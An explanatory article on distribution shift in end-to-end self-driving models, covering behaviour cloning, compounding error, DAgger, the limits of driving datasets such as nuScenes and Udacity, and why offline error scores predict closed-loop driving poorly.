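# Distribution shift in self-driving: whether models trained on recorded or simulated driving work in new conditions

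## How a steering model learns from recorded driving, and what distribution shift means

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a model's training or test data and the situations where the model is used. In self-driving, the training data come from a simulator or from recordings of particular roads on particular days, in the weather on those days, usually with a careful person driving. The car then has to work on other roads and other days. Engineers call conditions covered by the training data "in-distribution" and all others "out-of-distribution".

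The classical design of a self-driving car splits driving into modules. One finds the lane markings, another plans a path, a third turns the wheel, and programmers write the interfaces between them. An end-to-end design replaces some or all of these modules and interfaces with a single neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable values (its weights) that engineers tune on examples. A network that turns camera images into a steering command or a short planned path is a steering model; if it also controls speed, it is a driving model. Such a network learns whatever image features accompanied the right steering in its examples, without being told what a lane line is, so the choice of examples matters a lot.

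### Behaviour cloning

The usual way to train a steering model is behaviour cloning, in which the network learns to copy the action an expert driver took in each recorded situation. A person drives a car with a camera behind the windscreen, and a logger stores the steering angle next to each video frame. This gives a long list of pairs, each with an image x and a steering value a. During training the network takes in an image and puts out a steering value f(x), at first more or less at random. The training program subtracts the human's value, squares the difference and averages over a batch of n pairs:

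loss = (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − aᵢ)²

An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower this loss, and the program adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many passes through the recordings, the network's steering is close to the driver's on images that resemble the recorded ones.

When drivers with the same view steered differently, the output with the lowest squared error is the average of their choices. If half went left at a fork and half went right, that average points at the divider. The loss is also calculated separately for each frame, so it ignores where the network's own steering would have taken the car a second later. That omission causes most of the trouble with compounding error, described below.

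### ALVINN and DAVE-2

Accounts of behaviour cloning usually go back to ALVINN, a network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The first version, described in Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989), learned from 1,200 artificial road scenes rather than from a human driver. The program that drew each scene used the road's position to compute the correct answer, the curvature that would bring the van to the road's centre seven metres ahead. The network took in a 30 by 32 pixel camera image and a coarse laser range image, and had 45 output units for directions from sharp left to sharp right. On new artificial scenes it came within two units of the correct direction about 90% of the time. It also drove the van 400 metres at half a metre per second along a real path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunny autumn weather.

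Two years later Pomerleau had stopped training on artificial roads. One reason he gave in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) was that a network trained on roads that curved less than the test road failed at sharp bends. This would now be considered a clear example of distribution shift. Instead, a person drove the van at about four miles an hour for around five minutes while the network learned to imitate the steering.

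A competent driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no examples of steering back to it. Pomerleau created such examples by shifting each camera image in software to show the road from off-centre. He made seven shifts to the left and seven to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, and corrected the steering label for each copy to steer back to the middle.

DAVE-2, built by the chip maker NVIDIA, did much the same with a far larger network and real traffic. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, used about 72 hours of driving, mostly from New Jersey, in sun, rain, fog and snow, by day and by night. They kept only stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, and gave curves extra weight so that the network would not just learn to go straight. The steering label was 1/r, the inverse of the turning radius in metres,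 which passes smoothly through zero when the car drives straight. On a bend with a radius of 100 metres, the human's label is 0.010. If the network outputs 0.014, a turn with a radius of about 71 metres, that frame adds 0.000016 to the sum of squared errors.

The recording car carried three cameras side by side, but the finished car steers using only the centre one. The left and right cameras provided extra training images, each showing the road as the centre camera would see it if the car had drifted to that side. The team warped the images to simulate positions between the cameras, as well as rotations in which the car points away from the direction of the road. They labelled each of these views with a steering command that would return the car to its proper position and heading within two seconds.

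The rotations were essential. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes the network's first trials, on a small wheeled robot on a cycle path. With shifted views alone, the robot drove a few tens of metres and wandered off the path. It stayed on the path after the team added rotated views.

On a typical drive from the team's office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, DAVE-2 steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road into another, which the network could not do. If each human takeover counts as six seconds, as in the team's simulated tests, 98% works out to one takeover every five minutes. On ten miles of the Garden State Parkway, a divided highway, nobody had to intervene.

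The warped views caused a problem that took years to appear. The warp assumes flat ground, so it distorts poles, trees and other cars. In 2019, newer versions of the network kept improving in NVIDIA's test program, which made its images with the same kind of warp, but drove less steadily on real roads. Bojarski and colleagues traced this to the distortions, which the networks had learned to use to infer where the human driver had been. Real roads have no such distortions. On a scale from 0% (no influence from the human driver's offset) to 100% (following it exactly), networks often scored above 50%. The score fell below 5% once the team trained on hand-marked lane centres instead of the drivers' actual paths.

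The basic technique is still used. *Lao Siji* (2026) retrains the steering model of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, using 70,000 frames as seen from positions up to a metre off the driver's line and a few degrees off the driver's heading.

### Four kinds of shift

P(x, a) is the probability that an image x and a correct action a occur together in the training data, and Q(x, a) is the same probability in deployment. Distribution shift means that P and Q differ. Since P(x, a) = P(x) · P(a | x), the images may change while the correct action for each stays the same, or the correct action for the same image may change. More and better images of one country's roads help with the first kind of shift but cannot help with the second, because a network given only the image cannot determine which action is correct.

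The most familiar source of shift is a change in appearance, caused by weather, light or the camera itself. NVIDIA's car had this problem before a public demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017. The team had recorded training data on the demonstration course during a rainy spell, and Bojarski and colleagues write that the car drove worse when the sun came out. A much earlier robot from some of the same people tended to steer towards the sun when it was low in the sky. Both accounts are engineers' recollections without measurements, but people seldom exaggerate their own product's failures.

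Place covers road layout, roadside objects and traffic rules. At the same demonstration, the organisers changed the fencing and banners around the course shortly before the opening, and the car no longer kept to its lanes. Recording more data on the spot fixed both faults, which shows how narrowly the network had fitted its surroundings. Of the three, traffic rules are what change P(a | x), because a car on an empty two-way road should keep right in Boston but left in Singapore.

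Other road users also behave differently from one data set to the next. A model trained on recordings with long gaps between cars may have to deal with drivers who cut in. For example, *RoG-DAgger* (2026) reports that SimLingo, a recent driving model, often had a much shorter time to collision (the seconds until impact if everyone kept their course) when it drove in a simulator than in its training data. SimLingo's own driving may explain some of the difference, since a car that brakes late gets closer to the car in front.

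A steering model also causes distribution shift through its own errors, even when the weather, town and traffic stay the same. If it drives the same road on the same afternoon as the recording, it still steers slightly differently from the human. The car therefore reaches slightly different positions, where the camera shows views the human never recorded.

### Compounding error

Small mistakes that take the car into situations absent from the training data, where larger mistakes follow, are known as compounding error. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad it can get. Let T be the number of decisions in a drive, and let ε be the rate at which the model picks a different action from the expert's, measured on situations the expert reached. Each step costs between 0 and 1. If J(model) and J(expert) are the expected total costs of a drive,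 then

J(model) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Until the model makes a mistake, it is where the expert would have been, and there it errs with probability ε per step on average. Over T steps, the chance that it leaves the expert's path is therefore at most Tε. Once it has left, the training data no longer guarantee a low error rate, so in the worst case it incurs the maximum loss of 1 at every step, for a total of at most T. Multiplying these two bounds gives T²ε.

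Suppose a car makes 10 decisions a second for 60 seconds, so T = 600, and its error rate is 0.001 per decision. On the expert's own states, the expected number of errors is 600 × 0.001 = 0.6. The bound allows up to 600² × 0.001 = 360.

This is a worst case, because it assumes that a single mistake ruins the rest of the drive, and most cars that are 20 centimetres off centre are in no trouble. But mistakes can grow quadratically in some problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites one in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the previous item. In training it always gets the correct previous item, but in use it gets its own last prediction. With T = 600 and ε = 0.001, the formula for that problem gives about 126 mistakes, which is well below 360 but about 200 times 0.6.

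How easily a driver can undo a mistake determines whether the mild case or the bad one applies. Ross and colleagues measure this with a quantity u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small on a wide, empty road but may be as large as T on a mountain road without a barrier. In that case, even the remedy they propose has a guarantee no better than the one for plain copying.

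### DAgger

Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. DAgger first trains a model on the expert's driving, then lets that model drive and records the situations it gets into. The expert marks the right action for each situation. DAgger adds these new situation-action pairs to the existing data, trains again on everything, and repeats the process. The training data come to include the situations the model actually gets into and how to recover from them.

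After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate of the best available model on the situations collected during those rounds. If an expert can undo any mistake within two seconds, or 20 decisions, u is 20. For the same minute of driving, uTε is then 20 × 600 × 0.001 = 12 instead of 360.

Ross and colleagues tested this in a kart-racing game where the track floats in space and karts can fall off. A simple linear model steered from an image of 25 by 19 pixels. When it learned only from a human player's laps, more laps did not reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed a recovery. DAgger added data from the model's own mistakes, one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, and the kart had stopped falling off after 15 rounds. The game is very different from street driving, but it gives a clean comparison of the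 two kinds of data.

DAgger is hard to use on real roads because a partly trained model has to drive and someone has to label the results. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) says this manual labelling keeps DAgger from scaling. Current work tends to run the procedure in a simulator and replace the human with a second program that has access to the simulator's full state. According to *RoG-DAgger*, however, most end-to-end driving models still learn from a fixed set of expert driving data.

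Later theoretical work has found cases where total error grows more slowly than T² and cases where it grows faster. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studied behaviour cloning with a loss that penalises a model more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. The paper showed that if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, total error need only grow in proportion to T, and that consulting the expert during training, as DAgger does, doesn't improve on this without extra assumptions.

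That result favors plain copying only if the model can match the expert's action exactly, which is a reasonable assumption for chess moves but impossible for a steering angle, since the angle can take any value in a range. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs control problems in which small disturbances die out by themselves and the expert is smooth and predictable. Even if the imitator is also smooth and predictable, its error in use can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

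These are again constructed worst cases, and nobody has shown that lane keeping is one of them. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that models did better in experiments when they committed to several actions at a time, and that plain copying is enough if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible situations. The side cameras of DAVE-2 look like a rough way to get that spread without asking anyone to drive badly.

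### Offline and closed-loop evaluation

Offline, or open-loop, evaluation compares a steering model's outputs with recorded human driving without letting the model drive. Closed-loop evaluation lets the model drive, in a simulator or a car, so that its actions determine what it sees next. Closed-loop evaluation also works with recorded video. After each steering command, a program by Bojarski and colleagues computed where the car would now be, warped the next frame to match, and counted a human takeover whenever the car strayed more than a metre from the lane's centre.

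The choice between offline and closed-loop tests matters because only a closed-loop test can show compounding error. An offline test scores a model on states the expert reached, while a closed-loop test scores it on states it reached itself, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains in its survey of the field. Offline tests are common because they are cheap and repeatable and put nobody at risk. However, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), which compared only eight methods, found no reliable correlation between a model's distance from the human's path and how well it drove.

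## The Udacity and nuScenes datasets: what recorded driving contains and leaves out

Many research groups don't have their own recording car, so they train and test steering models on public datasets. The roads, times of day and weather in such a dataset determine which conditions count as in-distribution. Because the test drives usually come from the same recordings as the training drives, a good offline score is evidence of performance only in those conditions.

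### Udacity: one road on a sunny afternoon

Udacity, an online school, published its recordings as part of a project to have students around the world program an open-source self-driving car. The collection contains over 10 hours of driving, according to a copy of the project's description at ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

One Udacity release consists of two drives on 20 October 2016 along El Camino Real, the road from Udacity's office to San Francisco. The first lasted 1 hour 25 minutes and the second 1 hour 59 minutes. Neither includes rain or darkness. Udacity describes them as sunny afternoon and evening drives, but the second ended at 17:12, more than an hour before sunset. The driver tried to stay in one lane and left it only for obstacles and roadworks. Researchers later added artificial rain and fog to Udacity's images to create conditions the drives lacked.

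Udacity picked El Camino Real because the test drives for two of its student challenges would take place there, with only the centre camera's video available. A high score therefore showed that a network could predict steering on that road, but showed very little about how it would do on any other.

### nuScenes: 1,000 short scenes from two cities

The self-driving company nuTonomy recorded nuScenes to train networks that detect and track cars, pedestrians and other objects. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes the company's two recording cars, small electric Renaults that each had six cameras covering all directions, five radars and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. The cars drove in one part of Boston and three neighbourhoods of Singapore, so the dataset includes both right-hand and left-hand traffic.

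The nuScenes team selected 15 hours of driving from a larger set of recordings. These hours cover 242 kilometres at an average of 16 km/h. The team then picked 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each that showed something interesting, such as a turn, a construction site, an ambulance or a jaywalker. Boston supplies 55% of the annotated frames. Rain makes up 19.4% of the dataset, or about 65 minutes, and night makes up 11.6%, or about 39 minutes. Because people chose the scenes by hand, these shares don't measure how often a car in Boston or Singapore drives in the rain.

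*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports that 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving, even though its scenes were selected and most of the data come from intersections. The average speed is also low, so a network that learns from nuScenes is trained on very little driving at motorway speed.

### Wider coverage since 2016

Later datasets cover far more driving. The figures below come from Caesar and colleagues, a dataset comparison in *CROWD* (2026), NVIDIA, and the Academic Torrents listing for comma.ai, a driver-assistance company. The last row describes the recordings used in *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026), a study of networks that generate driving video.

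| Dataset | Year | Hours | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| comma.ai | 2016 | over 7 | highways |
| Udacity, El Camino drives | 2016 | 3.4 | one road in California |
| BDD100K | 2017 | about 1,000 | New York and San Francisco |
| nuScenes | 2019 | 5.5 | Boston and Singapore |
| Waymo Open | 2019 | 5.5 | three places in the US |
| NVIDIA PhysicalAI | 2025 | 1,727 | 25 countries, over 2,500 cities |
| NATIX | 2025 (recorded) | about 5,500 | 28 countries |

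A dataset's total hours do not show how many places it covers or how thoroughly. nuPlan, a dataset for testing planners, has about 1,200 hours from only four cities, according to *ReDrive* (2026). NVIDIA's dataset has 50% more hours, but an average of at most 41 minutes per city. It covers 25 countries, but they are less varied than that number suggests because all the recordings come from Europe and North America, according to *Towards Safer Cities* (2026). The NATIX recordings add Japan. Teams may also train on only a small part of a large dataset. *ReDrive*, for example, used 80 hours of NVIDIA's.

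Driving datasets rarely include crashes. In *Improving Generalization of Transfer Learning Across Domains Using Spatio-Temporal Features*, Akhauri, Zheng and colleagues (2021) needed collisions to train a network that recognises danger, but found so few in existing datasets that they took real ones from dashcam videos on YouTube.

With newer cars, it also matters whether a person or the car was driving. *PAVE* (2025) presents more than 140 hours of driving recorded in production cars such as the Tesla Model Y, with each stretch labelled as human or automated. Without those labels, a network trained by behaviour cloning may be copying another driving system and its faults.

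### Neighbouring frames in training and test

A test on recorded driving should measure how well a model handles something new. A random split of the video frames, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, is the simplest to set up, but it makes the test far too easy.

For a test frame in the middle of a recording, each of the two adjacent frames had a 20% chance of also going into the test set. The chance that both did is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so there is a 96% chance that at least one is in the training data. Counting two frames on either side, the chance that at least one of the four is in the training data is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.84%.

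Neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The cameras on the nuScenes cars took 12 images a second, so a car travelling at 16 km/h moves 37 centimetres between images, and its steering angle hardly changes. A network could get a low error by matching each image to the most similar training image and repeating its label, which would not help on a new road.

The remedy is to put each whole drive in either training or test. nuScenes splits its data by scene, with 700 scenes for training, 150 for validation (checks made while developing a model) and 150 for the final test. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* splits the NATIX data by whole trips, but each country makes up the same share of every part, so the test still covers only countries that are also in the training data.

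### The same streets in both splits

Splitting by drive doesn't help much if the cars kept returning to the same streets. nuScenes covers only about five square kilometres, and its cars drove many of the roads repeatedly. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja et al., 2023) measured the share of validation and test frames that lie within five metres of a training frame. In nuScenes, it is 79.4% for validation and 85.5% for test. In Argoverse 2, which covers 17 square kilometres across six US cities, it is 45.0% and 41.9%.

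To find out how much this matters, they split the data again by location, which cut the overlap to about 1% in nuScenes and zero in Argoverse 2. They then retrained networks that map nearby lane lines, road edges and crossings from camera images. The networks are scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as more of the predicted lines fall close to the real ones. The score of the best camera-based network on nuScenes fell from 72.7 to 26.2, and its score on Argoverse 2 fell from 65.3 to 55.2.

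Two further results make memorisation the likely explanation. One network, trained on the original split, drew a side road that was not visible in any of its camera images. Training on four times as many frames from the same drives raised the nuScenes score by as much as 24.9 points on the original split, whose test set includes streets from the training set, but by at most 0.7 on the geographic split, which tests on different streets.

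The overlap distorted comparisons between networks less. Their ranking stayed largely the same on the new splits, though some design choices that had looked valuable added little.

These results are all for map prediction, and *Localization Is All You Evaluate* reports no steering scores. Memorizing a street should help a planner less, because the correct plan depends partly on traffic, which changes between visits. But the bends and junctions stay the same, so some of the inflation probably carries over to steering scores.

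### Planners without a camera

A dataset of mostly straight driving causes a different problem, because it rewards a model that hardly steers. In 2023, two groups showed how large this effect is on nuScenes.

Several research systems used nuScenes to test planning. A planner takes the recorded scene as input and outputs the car's path for the next three seconds. The usual score is the L2 error, the distance in metres between the planned path and the path the human driver took, averaged over the points one, two and three seconds ahead. A second score, the collision rate, is the percentage of planned paths that run into another road user's recorded position. UniAD and VAD, two well-known systems, detect objects and lane lines, predict where other road users will go, and then plan the car's path.

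Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, built a planner with no camera or lidar at all. Its input was 21 numbers:

- the car's position and heading at four recent moments (12 numbers)
- its current velocity and acceleration, including how fast it was turning (6 numbers)
- a command to go left, straight or right (3 numbers)

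A small three-layer network with about 283,000 adjustable weights took these inputs and predicted six future positions and headings. Its average L2 error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, which used multiple cameras. VAD had a lower collision rate, 0.14% against 0.19%, but Zhai and colleagues point out that this difference amounts to two or three cases out of 4,819.

The collision rate was also flawed. The usual test program divided the surroundings into half-metre squares, a grid so coarse that the program counted about 2% of the human drivers' actual paths as collisions, although nobody had hit anything.

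Zhai and colleagues also added the inputs one group at a time. With only the past path, the error was 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49, then velocity to 0.35 and the command to 0.29. The last result is somewhat suspect because the command came from the recorded future. It was "left" if the car moved more than two metres to the left within the next three seconds, so the planner's input contained part of the answer. The full systems received the same command, so the comparison with them is fair in that respect.

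The authors called their network an "impractical toy" and expected camera-based planners to win in the end. Their target was the test.

### Why speed alone scores so well

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment more strictly. They removed the past path, because a human rather than the model had driven it, and kept only ego status (the car's own speed, acceleration and steering state) and the command. They also ran UniAD and VAD with and without ego status, and included a rule that continues straight ahead at the current speed.

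They added a third score, the share of planned paths that cross a road edge. All figures are averages over the one-, two- and three-second marks.

| Planner | Camera | Ego status | L2 error (m) | Collisions (%) | Road-edge crossings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | no | speed only | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Small network (Ego-MLP) | no | yes | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| VAD | yes | yes | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
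| VAD | yes | no | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| UniAD | yes | yes | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| UniAD | yes | no | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |

The small network without a camera matches the full systems on L2 error and collisions. Even the rule that never steers has a lower L2 error than UniAD without ego status, although it crosses a road edge more than four times as often.

For example, suppose the human drives straight on at 10 metres per second. A planner that has to estimate speed from images steers perfectly but puts the speed at 9. After 1, 2 and 3 seconds, its planned positions are 1, 2 and 3 metres short, an average error of 2 metres. A second planner gets the correct speed from the car but drifts sideways at half a metre per second. Its errors are 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, an average of 1 metre, and by the end it has left its lane. The second plan is much more dangerous but gets the better score. On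 straight roads, L2 error therefore mostly measures whether the planner has the correct speed.

Li and colleagues next changed VAD's inputs. When they blanked all the camera images, VAD could no longer detect objects, but its L2 error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Its collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54%. When they left the images alone and set the speed input to zero, the L2 error rose to 6.16 metres. With the speed input set to 100 metres per second, the error was 208 metres.

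Another test added artificial snow, fog, glare and rain to the camera images. Rain cut VAD's object-detection score from 45.5 to 29.1 and its map score from 47.0 to 13.0. In all four conditions, though, the L2 error stayed at 0.44 or 0.45 metres, and the collision rate was slightly lower than with clear images. A planner that makes little use of its cameras will look robust to bad weather in an offline test, but it will not be robust on the road, where it needs them to detect upcoming bends.

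The road-edge results give some evidence that cameras help with planning. UniAD with ego status crossed an edge about half as often as the small network. But the road-edge rate can also mislead. VAD had its best rate, 1.23%, when its speed input was zero, because a plan to stand still doesn't take the car off the road.

The imbalance can also lead engineers to choose the worse design. Li and colleagues trained a simple camera-based planner without ego status, then trained it again with the extra task of predicting the map. The extra task reduced the collision rate in turns from 2.25% to 0.78%, but raised it on straights from 0.40% to 0.91%. Because turns make up only 13% of the evaluation data, the overall rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89%. An engineer who compared only the overall rates would have rejected the planner that was much safer in turns.

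Optimising for a single score had a similar effect on UniAD. Its final step, which adjusts the path to avoid other road users, lowered collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% in the official version but raised road-edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%.

### How later benchmarks responded

Researchers disagreed about whether the problem was this one dataset or offline testing in general. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends offline tests, arguing that they are quick and that the problem is the number of easy straight scenes. To address this, it reports results separately for straight driving and steering, and with and without ego status. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) does much the same and finds that VAD performs significantly worse in turns.

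Scoring turns separately addresses the imbalance, but the planner's mistakes still never affect its later inputs. Li and colleagues doubted that removing ego status from the models would make nuScenes reliable. In the eight-method comparison described earlier, offline scores were only weakly related to actual driving, which also suggests that the problem goes beyond straight roads.

Bench2Drive instead tests a model by letting it drive in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. *EgoFSD* (2024) describes the benchmark as providing 1,000 clips recorded in CARLA, covering 44 kinds of traffic situation, 23 weather settings and 12 towns. The trained model then drives 220 test routes in the simulator. A model that only carries its current speed and direction forward will leave the road at the first bend. However, the images are artificial and the other cars follow programmed behaviour, which is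 why many researchers had preferred real recordings.

Papers still report the old scores alongside the new ones. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that adjusts a driving model as it runs, when fog or sensor noise degrades its images. On nuScenes, the method recovered 36.4% of the lost L2 accuracy on average. On NAVSIM, which scores a plan by simulating the car along it for a few seconds, it recovered 9.3% of the lost score. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the model adjusts over a whole scene on nuScenes but only once per sample on NAVSIM. Even so, the nuScenes result alone would have made the method look much more effective.

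### Steering error on other companies' recordings

A more direct way to look for distribution shift is to train on one dataset and test on another. Akhauri and colleagues did this for steering in 2021. Their network takes a series of images and keeps a memory of earlier ones, so it can use motion as well as appearance. They trained it first on CARLA and then on Udacity, adding image layers that mark edges and the regions another network identified as important. They compared it with one of their earlier networks, which had no memory.

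| Test data | Earlier network | New network | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, another town (simulator) | 3.21 | 1.9 | 40.8% |
| DeepDrive (simulator) | 3.8 | 2.9 | 23.7% |
| Udacity | 5.2 | 4.3 | 17.3% |
| Audi | 6.3 | 5.6 | 11.1% |
| Honda | 6.9 | 5.9 | 14.5% |
| Waymo | 7.2 | 6.1 | 15.3% |

The paper's text reports a gain of up to 23.7% on unseen real-world data, but its table lists that figure for DeepDrive, a simulator. On real recordings from datasets the network had not trained on, the gains range from 11.1% to 15.3%. These are reductions relative to the earlier network in an offline test, and they do not show whether either network could drive safely.

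The new network's error was 4.3 on Udacity and between 5.6 and 6.1 on the three unfamiliar datasets (Audi, Honda and Waymo), an increase of 30% to 42%. The earlier network's error increased by 21% to 38%. The new design lowered the error on every dataset, but the percentage increase on unfamiliar ones stayed about the same. Some of that increase may have come from routes with more bends rather than from unfamiliar images.

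The details are also reason for caution. The text gives the errors in degrees, but the table's heading has a percent sign. The text describes training on CARLA and then Udacity, but the caption gives "simulator data (Udacity)" for both phases. Even if the unit is degrees, the same steering-wheel angle turns different cars by different amounts. DAVE-2's designers avoided this problem by using the turning radius. The table also has no row for a network that always steers straight ahead, the first comparison a reader would want after seeing the nuScenes results.

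## The 2018 offline evaluation study: low prediction error and poor driving

A planner can get a good offline score on nuScenes without a camera, but this doesn't show how well offline error predicts the driving of models that do use one. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) compared offline and closed-loop test results for 45 steering models in the CARLA simulator. They found that two models with nearly the same prediction error could drive completely differently.

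### 45 steering models in two towns

The expert in this study was a program that had access to the exact map and the position of every car and pedestrian. It drove at 35 km/h on straight roads and slowed for turns. The team recorded 80 hours of its driving in one simulated town, in four kinds of weather, with a forward camera and two side cameras turned 30 degrees left and right. In 10% of the data, they briefly pushed the steering off course, so the recordings also include the program recovering.

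Each network took in a camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left at the next intersection", and predicted a steering angle. The expert program supplied the throttle and brake values, so the results concern only steering.

The models differed in the amount of training data (from 12 minutes to 80 hours), the cameras and noise in that data, the number of layers, the loss, and the measures to stop the network from memorising its training images. The team tested every model at 11 points during training. Each test was 25 drives to a destination, among other cars and pedestrians. One set was in the training town at noon in clear weather, and another was in a second town in light rain at sunset. The training data included neither that town nor that weather.

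For the offline test, the team recorded separate expert driving in both conditions, so the offline error for the new town was measured on images of that town. Engineers seldom have such recordings when they want to predict how a car will drive in an unfamiliar city. The study therefore evaluated offline testing in a more favorable setting than usual.

### Measures of steering error

The team compared six offline measures. In the definitions below, aᵢ is the expert's steering in frame i, âᵢ is the model's, vᵢ is the car's speed and n is the number of frames.

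- **Squared error** is (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)², the usual training loss.
- **Absolute error** is (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − âᵢ|, which gives large mistakes less weight.
- **Speed-weighted absolute error** multiplies each frame's absolute error by vᵢ, because a steering mistake does more harm at high speed.
- **Cumulative speed-weighted error** is (1/n) Σᵢ |Σₜ (aᵢ₊ₜ − âᵢ₊ₜ) vᵢ₊ₜ|, where t runs from 0 to T. It adds up the errors over a stretch of driving before it removes the sign, so errors to the left and right cancel.
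- **Quantised classification error** sorts every steering angle into left, straight or right, and counts the frames where model and expert fall into different classes.
- **Thresholded relative error** is the share of frames where |âᵢ − aᵢ| is at least α|aᵢ|. With α = 0.1, a frame counts as wrong if the model is off by 10% or more of the expert's angle.

Comparing two models with the same squared error shows why it is useful to add up errors over time. Suppose a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres drives at 10 metres per second on a straight road. The first model always turns the front wheels 1 degree too far to the left. The car's heading changes by 10 × tan(1°) / 2.7 = 0.065 radians per second, or 3.7 degrees per second. If nothing corrects the error, after 3 seconds the car has moved ½ × 10 × 0.065 × 3² = 2.9 metres sideways, which puts most of it in the next lane.

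The second model is also wrong by 1 degree in every frame, but its error alternates between left and right every 0.1 seconds. The car's heading swings out by less than 0.4 degrees and comes back, and after 3 seconds the car has moved about 0.1 metres sideways. Both models have a squared error of 1. Over those 30 frames, the sum in the cumulative measure is 30 × 1 × 10 = 300 for the first model and 0 for the second.

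Both models are wrong in every frame, so they have the same thresholded relative error. This measure addresses a different weakness of squared error, which penalizes a half-degree error equally at every steering angle. If the expert steers 10 degrees in a bend and the model steers 10.5, the car still makes the turn. If the expert steers 1 degree and the model steers 1.5, the model has turned the wheels 50% more than it should. Only the second frame counts as wrong under the relative measure.

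### How well each measure predicted driving

The team calculated the correlation between each offline measure and the share of completed drives. They reported the size of each coefficient without its sign, because lower error should go with more completed drives. A coefficient of 0 therefore means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one. These are the results for the new town, after removing the worse half of the models on each offline measure.

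| Offline measure | Recorded images used | Correlation with completed drives |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | forward camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error | with noise in the steering | 0.54 |
| Squared error | three cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute error | forward camera | 0.61 |
| Quantised classification error | forward camera | 0.65 |
| Thresholded relative error | forward camera | 0.64 |

A correlation coefficient of 0.39 means that a straight-line relation accounts for about 15% of the variation (0.39 squared), so the standard measure on standard recordings is a weak predictor of which of the better models can drive.

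Speed-weighting and accumulation did not raise the correlation above that of plain absolute error. Codevilla and colleagues call this surprising, because a steady bias should lead to a crash and random jitter shouldn't. One possible reason is that a recording contains no information about how a model reacts to its own drift. In the example above, the first model ends up in the next lane only if it keeps making the same error as the view changes. A model with a small bias near the lane's centre may steer back firmly once it is half a metre off, which can't be measured from images taken at the centre.

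The side cameras and the noise supply off-centre images, which is probably why squared error predicted driving better with either of them. The side cameras improved the prediction more than any new formula did, but the noise improved it less than switching to absolute error did. With three cameras, squared error predicted completed drives about as well as the distance driven between infractions, a closed-loop score that had a correlation of 0.77 with completed drives. The extra cameras mattered much less for training, since models trained with one camera or with three drove about equally well.

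Most of the improvement from new formulas came from no longer squaring the error, which raised the coefficient from 0.39 to 0.61. The best of the more elaborate measures added only 0.04. The coefficients aren't exactly comparable, because each was calculated only on the half of the models that scored better on that measure.

### Low error at home, poor driving away

The study's results for individual models are the most directly relevant to distribution shift. Five of the models are listed below, with success rates converted into completed drives out of 25.

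| Model | Squared error, familiar town | Squared error, new town | Drives completed, familiar town | Drives completed, new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cameras, no noise | 0.0004 | 0.0086 | 21 | 2 |
| Shallow network | 0.0005 | 0.0111 | 17 | 3 |
| One camera, no noise | 0.0007 | 0.0066 | 21 | 1 |
| Training data balanced by steering angle | 0.0011 | 0.0066 | 23 | 14 |
| Trained on absolute error | 0.0012 | 0.0061 | 24 | 13 |

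The third and fourth models have the same squared error in the new town, but one completed a single drive there and the other completed 14.

Error in the familiar town was an even worse guide to driving in the new town. Every listed model with an error of 0.0007 or less in the familiar town completed at most 3 of 25 drives in the new one. The four models that did best in the new town completed 9 to 14 drives and had errors of 0.0011 to 0.0013 in the familiar town. Very low error on familiar roads may mean that a network has fitted those roads too closely. The worst models, trained on an hour of data or less, had high errors in both towns, so higher error did not reliably mean better driving.

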